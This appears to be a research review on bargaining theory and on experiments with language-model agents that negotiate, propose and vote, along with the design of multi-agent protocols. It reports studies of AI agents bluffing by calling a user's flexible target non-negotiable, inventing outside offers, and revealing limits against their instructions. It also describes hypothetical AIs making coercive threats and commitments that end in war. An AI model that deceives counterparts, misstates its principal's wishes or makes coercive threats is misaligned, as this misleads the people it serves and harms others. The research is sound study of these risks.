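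Suppose A and B take turns making offers for dividing 100 points, get nothing while they negotiate, and value a payoff one round later at 98 per cent of the same payoff now. Let *x* be what the proposer can keep. The responder can refuse, make the next offer and keep *x* then, which is worth 0.98*x* now, so the proposer has to offer 0.98*x*. The proposer therefore keeps *x* = 100 − 0.98*x*, or about 50.5 points, and the responder gets about 49.5.

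Suppose B can leave at any time and get 30. B has no reason to leave when staying gets B about 50, so A can ignore the threat to leave. If B could get 60 by leaving, A would have to offer 60, but no more. The outside option sets a minimum for B's share and otherwise does not affect it.

The result is different if B gets 30 when negotiations break down by accident, which can happen after any refusal. B cannot avoid this risk by choosing to stay, so the fallback affects every offer. If the parties want to agree because of this risk rather than impatience, and the risk in each round is small, they divide the surplus beyond their fallbacks about equally. If A gets nothing after a breakdown, B receives about 65, which is 30 plus half of the remaining 70.

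| What B can get without a deal | B's share if A makes the only offer | B's share with counter-offers, if B must choose to leave | B's share with counter-offers, if breakdown is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | about 50 | about 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | about 80 |

If A alone makes offers, cutting B's outside option from 30 to 10 gains A 20 points. If B can make counter-offers, the cut gains A nothing, because B would not have taken the outside option even at 30. The same reasoning applies to a war that begins only if one side chooses it. If both sides can make counter-offers and neither has the prize while they talk, they divide it about equally in the second and third rows of the war table. In the first row, A gets 0.58 because it would otherwise fight.

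### The race to commit first

In the opening example, B could not get more by announcing that it would refuse anything under 50, because it would have no reason to keep its word. If B could bind itself to that refusal before A made the offer, A would have to offer 50. B could just as well bind itself to refuse anything under 99. A would still make the offer, but B would have made the real ultimatum. A therefore has a reason to bind itself even earlier.

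Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in a commitment race. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect the threat to work, and they give in to credible threats themselves. The agent that commits first can then control the other. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, whether or not it acts earlier in time.

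The danger is that both sides may commit without knowing that the other has. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent systems might foresee this outcome and choose better commitments, but he replies that the race gives them a reason to commit before they have thought it through. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI may be able to bind itself just by changing its code, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He hopes that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would be too foolish to do much harm, but he would not rely on it. He describes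 his claims as strong, vague and weakly held.

A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligent AI can easily resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other party. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposed solution might stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster.

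The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar danger in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). An AI could hand its negotiations to a successor whose instructions the other side can inspect. This could help AIs cooperate, since each could promise to cooperate only if the other had made the same promise. But if inspection takes time, two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before either learns of the other's demand.

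They could try to avoid this by promising to withdraw the demand if it is incompatible with the other's. But an AI known to back down in this way invites others to demand more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment.

### Why less destructive conflict can make matters worse

Suppose two AIs can each demand 60 or 40 of 100 points, without knowing the other's choice. If both demand 60, they fight and get 10 each. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 points equally.

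| | If the other demands 60 | If the other demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that demands 60 gets | 10 | 60 |
| An AI that demands 40 gets | 40 | 50 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one equilibrium, each AI demands 60 a quarter of the time, so they fight one time in 16, and each gets 47.5 on average.

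Making the fight less destructive, so that each side gets 30 from it instead of 10, makes both AIs worse off because it encourages higher demands. In the corresponding equilibrium, each AI demands 60 half the time, they fight one time in four, and the average payoff falls to 45.

To avoid this problem, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, agreements that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been by default, however the parties would have played. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates why this is useful with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. We would have to predict how they would play Chicken to say which option was better for them. We can say that a safe Pareto improvement is better without making such a prediction.

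One way to construct such an agreement is to replace the original game with another that has better payoffs but gives the players the same incentives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second player can also concede, which always gives that player less than swerving, so they would never choose it voluntarily. But conceding leads to payoffs of 8 and 0, a larger total than any other outcome.

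The players agree to choose between "dare" and "swerve" only on paper, and then to act and pay each other according to what they wrote.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 for the one who dares, 1 for the other | 5 for the one who dares, 3 for the other |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

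For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first gives 3 of its 8 points to the second. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling does not change which gambles a player should take, so neither player has a new reason to dare. Nobody ends up worse off. Both players gain, except when one dares and the other swerves, in which case only the one who swerves gains.

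This method does not work for the demand game above, because every outcome except the fight already uses all 100 points. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside bettor. The AIs agree that if both demand 60, they will keep 10 points each and pay the other 80 to the bettor instead of fighting. A bettor who expects this to happen one time in 16 should be willing to pay 5 points for the contract in advance. Each AI receives 2.5 of that, whatever happens next, so its average payoff rises from 47.5 to 50. The incentives stay the same because a clash still leaves each AI with only 10 from the game.

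The bettor can lose money, so the agreement is safe only for the players. It also requires that the bettor cannot influence the game and that the players learn nothing about each other from the price. With a suitable bettor, such agreements exist in nearly every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their other methods on random two-player games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements much more common, though random payoffs may not resemble those in real conflicts.

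An older version of the idea is the *surrogate goal*, which Oesterheld first proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An AI that expects threats adopts an additional goal, such as preserving an otherwise worthless object. It gives in to threats against the object exactly as often as it would give in to threats of real harm. If destroying the object is slightly easier than doing real harm, others will threaten the object instead. They get about as much as before when the threat succeeds, but when it fails, they destroy only the object.

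### Would anyone accept such an agreement?

Safe Pareto improvements assume that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally for games without strictly dominated actions. That is reasonable if the agreement comes as a surprise, but an AI that expects one may make more aggressive demands from the start because it knows a clash will do less damage. DiGiovanni therefore expects AIs to join only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. How to define and check this condition is still an open question.

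*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain through programs that can base their actions on each other's code. Each program makes the demand it would have made anyway. If the demands are incompatible, the programs renegotiate. They propose less destructive outcomes and accept one if their proposals match. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one AI demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent, and by default the second would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still try to seize control, but neither uses the device.

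The three authors identify conditions under which each agent prefers to take part. These include assumptions about what the agents believe, and DiGiovanni's agenda treats some of those assumptions as doubtful. For example, an agent might stay out to appear more aggressive if it expects others to respond by demanding less. The original justification also has a gap, because an agreement that is better than the default strategies is not necessarily one an agent should choose over every other strategy. The version with renegotiation is meant to close this gap by improving on any strategies the agents might have started with.

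DiGiovanni thinks any AI clever enough to fight a catastrophic war is likely, but not certain, to find these agreements without help, since developers or early AIs could rule them out by mistake. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its own values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human was available to approve one. When a researcher commenting on the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements would help, DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important.

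Even if everyone wants an agreement, they may disagree about which one. In the demand game, the AIs could divide the bettor's 5 points in many ways, each of which would be a safe Pareto improvement. If only one AI could propose a division, it could keep all 5 points, because the other would be no worse off than in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments generally makes it harder to select one agreement.

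DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution. Each agent accepts a set of possible improvements, but none that the other side would prefer to the agent's complete surrender. Under their assumptions, the agents can then find an outcome that leaves neither worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. If one AI demands 60 per cent and the other demands 80, the first is sure of at least 20 per cent and the second of at least 40. They still have to settle how to divide the remaining 40 per cent.

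## How language-model agents propose and vote

In theory, a setter works out which proposals will pass, and a responder refuses anything worth less than its fallback. Language-model agents often fail as setters even when they can see every payoff. As responders, they range from nearly faultless to very poor, depending on the model and how hard an offer's value is to calculate.

### Setters that lose votes they could have won

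Fuad Ali's November 2026 experiment is the closest to the setter model. (The economist who proved the theorems on agenda control is a different Ali.) Qwen3-Next-80B played all three representatives, and Ali prompted each one to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly requested a plan, and the setter then made the only offer, which needed all three votes to pass.

In one game, the plans paid the following points.

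| Plan | Setter's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| The setter's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group gets 42 without a deal but only 33 under the setter's favourite option, so its representative will vote no and that option cannot pass. Both compromises can pass, so the setter should offer the one that gives its own group 57. Instead it offered its favourite, the requesting group's representative voted no, and the setter's group got 41. Its favourite would have been the right offer under majority rule, because the third group also gains from it.

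The final experiment had 60 games with this structure. In each game, two copies of the setter saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw the number of groups that would gain under each plan.

| What the setter offered | Without the counts | With the counts | Result of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compromise that paid the setter more | 2 | 14 | All passed |
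| The requested compromise | 4 | 17 | All passed |
| A plan that would cost the requesting group points | 54 | 29 | All failed |

A setter that reasoned backwards would have made the first offer in all 60 games. Without the counts, the language-model setter did so in two. The counts raised the number of successful deals from 6 to 31, an increase of about 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59). In an earlier set of 60 games, the copy of the setter that saw neither the counts nor the reminder reached 1 deal that helped everyone, and the copy that saw both reached 37.

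The voters were the same model as the setter, and they rejected every harmful offer. Each voter only had to compare its own payoff under the offer with its payoff under the fallback, and it was shown both. The setter had to make that comparison for another player and choose its offer accordingly, which is the step that backward induction adds. In Ali's screening beforehand, the model picked its own highest payoff in 11 of 12 trials and voted correctly in all 12. A smaller model narrowly failed this screening, so the perfect voting record is weak evidence about models in general.

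Even with the counts, the setter did not do especially well. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a setter that picked at random would have proposed one of them half the time, about as often as the setter with the counts did. A setter that put the other side's request to a vote would have proposed one of them in all 60 games. The setter with the counts also may not have been predicting votes, since it could have followed a simple rule such as "choose a plan marked three".

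Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar gap in bargaining over deals with several attributes. When they told an agent what its partner wanted, the agent described those preferences accurately and early in its written reasoning. But the information did not reliably get the agent a better deal. Agents often offered what the partner valued without asking in return for what they themselves valued most. When agents had to spell out such trades before each offer, their individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

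### The same setter under majority rule

In an earlier study, Ali had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since followed with newer ones, play under both majority rule and unanimity. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans improved on the fallback for everyone. The setter made an opening offer, the other two representatives made counter-proposals, and the setter then chose a final offer. Ali ran the last stage twice, with and without the messages sent with the proposals, which gave 24 final votes under each rule.

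| Rule | Final offers that passed | Passed offers that left a group below its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 of 24 | 15 |
| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | 0 |

The result under majority rule resembles the theory, in which a setter wins the votes it needs and puts the burden on the remaining group. All 15 deals would have failed if they had needed three votes. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that the setter will settle for the one plan that everyone prefers to no deal. But the setter put that plan to a final vote only twice, and the other representatives never suggested it in their 24 counter-proposals.

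The students in Bilbao also passed fewer proposals under unanimity, though far more than these agents did. The games differ too much for a close comparison, but both suggest that a veto protects responders but causes many deals to fail. Even with these lost deals, the worst-off group in Ali's games got about 5 points more under unanimity, on a scale from 0 to 100. That average also includes six games in which interests did not conflict.

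Ali then replayed the games up to the final offer with a new prompt for the setter. In it, he or she counted the groups that would gain from each plan, repeated how many votes the offer needed, and told the setter to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the setter proposed the compromise nine times, compared with once under the standard prompt. Nobody voted on these offers, but the requesting representatives in the later experiment accepted every plan that helped them.

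A wrong guess about the votes matters most when there is only one offer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller could exchange up to ten offers, and they reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations. They needed about three rounds on average, whereas perfectly rational parties would have needed 1.25. Agents that misjudge each other can therefore still find a deal by trial and error, though the extra rounds leave them worse off if delay is expensive.

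### Accepting less than no deal

A fallback protects a responder only if the responder refuses anything worse. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents accepted offers worse than their fallback. In their games, five parties negotiated the terms of a project by choosing one of four options on each of five issues, which makes 1,024 possible packages. Each party had private scores for the options. Four of the parties would each get between 60 and 70 points out of 100 if the talks failed. The fifth secretly wanted them to fail.

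The five parties took turns proposing packages for up to 15 rounds, and the first package to get four votes took effect. The prompt gave each party's no-deal payoff and called it "a floor, not a target". Each model played all five parties in 200 games. Two of the models played both with and without *reasoning*, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Share of agreements in which a party accepted less than its no-deal payoff |
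|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 199 of the 200 games, but in about two-thirds of those agreements at least one party would have been better off with no deal. The four ordinary parties gained an average of only about 5 points over their no-deal payoffs, compared with 16 when the model reasoned. A high agreement rate can therefore be a bad sign. Reasoning helped both models a lot, but about one in seven of GPT-5.4-Mini's agreements still left at least one party worse off than no deal.

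In the opening example, B gets 20 points without a deal. Suppose B's agent sometimes accepts 10 by mistake. If A can make only one offer, it should still offer 20 unless the agent accepts 10 at least 89 per cent of the time, because a refusal would lose A the 80 points it could have had. But if A can try again without penalty, it should always start with 10, even if the agent rarely makes the mistake. When the agent accepts 10 half the time, A earns 85 points on average instead of 80.

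The proposers in the experiment did not know the others' no-deal payoffs, so they could not directly exploit such mistakes. The table's percentages also describe whole agreements, and several parties may vote on many packages before one passes, so the chance that a party mistakenly accepts any one offer is lower than the table might suggest.

Liang and Xu found a similar divide. In their study, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Both got nothing if they failed to agree, and both had instructions to reject contracts that would lose them money. In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained against itself, for 2,160 negotiations in all. The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, never accepted a losing contract. Middle-tier models accepted one in 0.6 per cent of cases,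 and the lowest-tier models in 19.2 per cent.

Nearly all the losing contracts came from the two models without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20 per cent). These were also the oldest models, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Sarker and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because they switched it on and off in the same model.

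Agents also seem more likely to accept a losing deal when the loss is harder to calculate. Buyers accepted losing contracts in 5.1 per cent of negotiations and sellers in only 1.4 per cent. A seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, while a buyer has to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. Ali's voters, who never accepted a loss in the Qwen games, saw the two payoffs side by side on the ballot, whereas the parties in Sarker and colleagues' games had to add up five scores first. The studies used different models, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it implies that an agent may know its fallback exactly and still accept a worse deal.

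### Refusing too much

Agents can also turn down deals that would help them. Two of the four ordinary parties in Sarker and colleagues' games had instructions to bargain hard and reject packages that barely beat no deal. When Gemini-2.5-Flash played these parties with reasoning, it refused 72 per cent of the packages that would have left them better off than no deal. Grok-4.1-Fast, also with reasoning, refused 81 per cent.

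Refusing a package makes sense while a better one may still come. But more than half of these two models' games ended without agreement, even though every game had at least eight packages that would have helped all four ordinary parties, and those four had enough votes to pass a package.

Sarker and colleagues also ran versions in which the agents rated their trust in each other and carried the ratings from game to game. By the fifth game, the agents usually gave the saboteur their lowest rating. Yet in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games, a single hard bargainer had joined the saboteur in voting down a package that all four ordinary parties should have preferred to no deal. A package could survive one no vote but not two, so the hard bargainer's vote decided the result. The hard bargainer recognised this in its private reasoning in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

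The trust scores alone did not significantly raise the number of agreements, but explaining how to use them sometimes did. In a variant with only one hard bargainer, such instructions at best raised Grok's agreement rate from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent and Gemini's from 36.5 to 52.5. Proposers also became more likely to design packages that could pass without the saboteur's vote. Like Ali's setter, these agents had the information they needed but did much better when the prompt spelled out its implications.

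Prompts affect refusals in simpler games as well. According to a literature summary in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), language models, like people, often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximizers. Whoever writes an agent's instructions therefore partly determines the lowest offer it will accept. An instruction to maximize would prevent some failed deals, but a setter who knew of it could safely offer very little.

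### Whether a better alternative brings a better deal

Liang and Xu set both sides' fallbacks at zero, so they did not test whether an agent with a better fallback gets more. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied the fallbacks in negotiations over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000. In 100 negotiations per model, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus.

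Shah and colleagues then changed the prompts to give one side either a strong alternative and little time pressure, or a weak alternative and a lot of time pressure. The table shows the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
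| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. Only GPT-4.1-mini came close to this pattern, and only for buyers. Two models settled at the same price in every column. With o4-mini, strong sellers got less than weak ones and strong buyers paid more.

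Ignoring an outside option can be reasonable, since it may have no effect when both sides can make counter-offers, as they could here. Time pressure should matter, but the experiment changed it together with the outside options, so it is unclear from the results which of the two the agents failed to use. Neither explanation accounts for why a weak seller got almost $9,000 more than a strong one.

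In the original negotiations, sellers played by three of the models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions, and so gave up the advantage of making the other side guess. In 7 per cent of cases, o4-mini instead invented an alternative it did not have, compared with 3 per cent for people.

All four models were small, inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models did not negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that. Liang and Xu's much wider range of models shows clear improvement in avoiding losses, but not in every aspect of bargaining.

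### The advantage of answering first

When several parties can make offers, the order in which the offers arrive can matter more than their content. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which shopping agents bought meals or building work from agents representing businesses. The researchers prompted each shopping agent to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each experiment ran five times.

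The shopping agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The smallest gap they report was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

The order of businesses in the search results, by contrast, made little difference to the stronger models. This suggests that the agents stopped looking once they had an acceptable proposal, rather than simply preferring whatever was listed first.

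Such an agent gives the fastest business something close to a setter's power, because it treats the first offer as the only one even though the customer is free to compare offers. In the simulation, an order was worth twice its average price to the customer. If the agent accepted any price that left the customer a gain, a business that was sure to answer first could in principle have charged nearly twice the average price. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether early proposers could raise their prices this way.

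They did find that more choice could leave customers worse off. When search results increased from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. One explanation they suggest is that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so a poor offer is more likely to arrive first.

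Newer versions of most of these models have since come out, but researchers still find order effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of how sellers can influence shopping agents, reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first and warns that any test based on agents' choices must control for it. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents' preferences, requires a model to pass a check for the first-proposal effect before its choices count as evidence of its preferences.

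### Two parties who can both make offers

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the order of proposals explained practically none of the variation in how the parties divided the surplus. Buyers got 54.1 per cent of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8 per cent when the seller did.

This is compatible with the marketplace result, because a seller in the supply-chain game had no rivals and the buyer could make a counter-offer. The theory also predicts only a modest advantage for the first proposer. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent for both sides and there is no deadline, the first proposer should get about 52.6 per cent, about 5 points more than the other side.

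Several other things mattered more than the order. The most important was patience, which the prompt stated as a number for each side and which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain. Buyers who were much less patient than the seller should have got about 13 per cent of the surplus but got 40, while much more patient buyers should have got 91 per cent but got 71. Agents with more bargaining strength thus got more but, like people in the laboratory, only partly exploited their advantage.

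The choice of model also affected the split, and being the stronger bargainer helped far more than making the first offer. When each model bargained against itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35 per cent, but when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the buyer got 52 per cent. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent on average against flagship models from OpenAI and Google.

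An agent's opening offer also seems to matter. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the parties' priorities did. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a moderate correlation, typically 0.39 within a model, between how much an agent demanded in its opening offer and what it ended up with. The correlation alone does not prove that demanding more at the start causes a better result.

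Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models across seven games. Their study includes the newest models in this group, among them GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 Flash. In one game, which they call the ultimatum game, two sides divide $100, but both can make counter-offers, so it does not test a sole agenda-setter.

They mainly compared agents that worked alone from written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user. Adding a user raised a party's payoff by 13.7 per cent on average, and by 26 per cent in the $100 game. Agents with a user made more demanding opening offers on average and usually conceded in smaller steps. A user who replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain, so the benefit came from what the user told the agent.

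Agents with a user were also more likely to bluff about their limits. The share of negotiations in which agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit rose from about 3 to 17 per cent. In one negotiation, the user described a figure as a strong target but not a minimum, and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Bluffing had almost no relation to the payoff, with a typical correlation of 0.08.

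## Proposal rights and default rules in systems of AI agents

Whoever builds a system of negotiating agents has to decide which agents can put a proposal to a binding decision, and what takes effect if no proposal passes. Legislatures set these rules in constitutions and rules of procedure, while in a system of agents they are in prompts, configuration files and message formats. The rules can give one agent most of the bargaining power before the negotiation starts.

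### One party with the last word

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduces a game that later experiments have adapted. Six parties negotiate over a project, such as an airport, by choosing one option on each of five issues, which makes 720 possible packages. The company behind the project opens with its ideal package. Over the next 24 rounds, the agents speak in random order and either support an earlier package or suggest another, but nothing they suggest is binding. The company then proposes a final package, which takes effect if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the company and the party that provides the budget. Otherwise each party gets its no-deal payoff, which usually equals its minimum.

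The company is thus an agenda setter that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer after a long discussion. It cannot see the others' scores, and only about 55 packages can pass, so it has to use the discussion to find one. A program accepts or rejects the final package for each responder by comparing the responder's score with its minimum. A responder can therefore neither accept a bad package by mistake nor refuse an adequate one in the hope of a better one. In theory, a setter that knew the others' minimums could leave the parties it needs with little more than these.

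Only the last package counts, so some games failed even though the company had earlier proposed a package that could pass. With the most successful prompt, GPT-4's final package passed in 81 per cent of games, but the company had proposed a package that could pass at some point in every game. With another prompt, the final package passed in 45 per cent of games, and the company had proposed one that could pass in 80 per cent. It therefore ended on a failing package after finding a workable one in about a third of the games with that prompt.

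### Proposers who take turns

Sarker and colleagues adapted this game so that the parties take turns proposing packages and vote on each one. This removes the fixed agenda setter and lets responders reject any package. As the previous section showed, some models accept packages that are worse than no deal, while others reject good ones until time runs out.

In *MASTraceBench* (2026), two agents divide a set of items, and the agent that refuses an offer makes the next one. Both get zero if the rounds run out. If delay does not reduce the payoffs, backward induction implies that the agent proposing in the last round has the whole advantage. With an odd number of rounds, that agent also makes the first offer. A developer who changed the limit from six rounds to seven would, in theory, shift the agenda-setter's power from one agent to the other.

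Programs that negotiate in larger groups often use the *stacked alternating offers protocol*, in which agents take turns accepting the latest offer or making a new one. If they never all accept the same offer, each agent gets its reservation value. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, found that agents can get stuck even though all of them can propose. Each of their agents made a new offer only if every other agent had made at least as many new offers as it had. In one case, the first agent kept repeating an old offer, the second kept accepting it and the third kept refusing it. Acceptances did not count as new offers, so the first and third agents waited for the second to make one, which it had no reason to do. Counting acceptances solved the problem.

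They rejected a more generous strategy, in which an agent matches whichever opponent has made the most offers. Two agents that follow it can keep conceding in response to each other while a third concedes almost nothing, and they may end up offering the third nearly everything it wants.

### Chairs, judges and moderators

Some systems let one agent decide alone. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares ways for a group of agents to choose an answer to a question. Under the judge protocol, the agents discuss the question for three rounds and write one answer each, and a new agent then writes the final answer. This judge has more power than an agenda setter because no one can vote its answer down. In one of the versions with a moderator, the other agents can communicate only with the moderator, who alone sees every message and so has more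 information than they do.

A chair's instructions can strongly affect a group's decision. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discuss a patient's spinal condition and one of them, the chair, decides. They used 20 published cases and kept the medical reports the same in every run, changing only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. The chair chose immediate surgery in 57 per cent of runs with no assigned personality, 93 per cent when prompted to be autocratic and 2 per cent when prompted to be avoidant. Under every prompt, it still planned surgery in at least 88 per cent of its rulings, so the personality mainly changed the timing.

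In a smaller test on ten of the cases, using a different model for the chair and deputy changed these shares by only 3 to 20 points. The autocratic and avoidant chairs repeated their own rulings more often than the neutral chair did, but only about as often as expected by chance for chairs that nearly always choose the same option. Consistent rulings are therefore weak evidence that a chair is reliable.

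All the agents in this department serve the same patient. If they represented parties with opposed interests, whoever wrote the chair's prompt could probably favour one side, but Bai and colleagues did not test this.

### When the first agent's answer is the default

In Kaesberg's voting protocols, the agents discuss for three rounds, write one answer each and vote. A tie leads to more discussion and another vote. If the agents reach the maximum number of rounds without a decision, then, unusually, the first agent's answer takes effect.

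This does little harm in Kaesberg's experiments, where the agents answer test questions and none gains from having its own answer chosen. Agents with opposed interests would have reason to exploit the rule. Two agents who each vote for their own plan tie every time, and the first agent wins by waiting. Three agents who vote for themselves also tie, but the second and third can break the tie by uniting behind one plan, unless everyone must agree.

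Suppose three agents must all agree on how to split 100 points, and one of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The table lists the payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| If the offer fails | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Agent 3 proposes | Average if the proposer is drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 100 | 33.3 each |
| Each gets 30 | 40, 30, 30 | 30, 40, 30 | 30, 30, 40 | 33.3 each |
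| Agent 1's own plan takes effect | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |

A fixed setter keeps all 100 when the fallback is 0, but only 40 when the fallback is 30, because it has to give the others 60 in total. Drawing the setter at random gives each agent the same average payoff in both cases, but the higher fallback makes the draw much less risky, since each agent gets 30 or 40 instead of 0 or 100.

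In the last row, agent 1 writes a plan that gives itself all 100 points. The other two can veto any offer and make their own, but neither power helps them, because a veto brings agent 1's plan into effect and agent 1 will accept nothing below 100. Choosing the first agent at random would equalise the agents' average points, but one agent would still take everything. All of this is inference from the theory, since Kaesberg's agents had no opposed interests.

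A developer can provide the safer fallback of 30 each only if someone can distribute the 90 points without a deal. A platform could do this if it already held the resource and divided it by a fixed rule. If the points exist only when the agents cooperate, the fallback is 0.

### Who chooses the rules

In research software, the developer usually chooses the rules. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind Kaesberg's experiments, in which a configuration file sets who speaks when, who sees which messages and how the group decides. These choices affect accuracy. On a set of murder mysteries, agents that voted were right 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for agents that had to reach a consensus. Consensus did somewhat better on knowledge questions. Such tests help a developer choose a rule for finding correct answers, but they don't show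 how a rule divides gains between rivals.

Agents that belong to different companies need a common standard. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it. It standardises how agents describe themselves, delegate tasks, exchange messages and deliver results (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, but these labels do not determine what each side gets if a negotiation fails.

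*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes adding a format for alternating offers to A2A messages, with a list of permitted moves and a deadline that neither side can change. In tests on two Llama models, agents that used the format always reached a deal, while those that negotiated freely did so in 90 and 93 per cent of cases. The benefit is smaller than it looks, because two of one model's three failures were deals that the software had failed to recognise. The format does not specify what the parties get if they do not agree.

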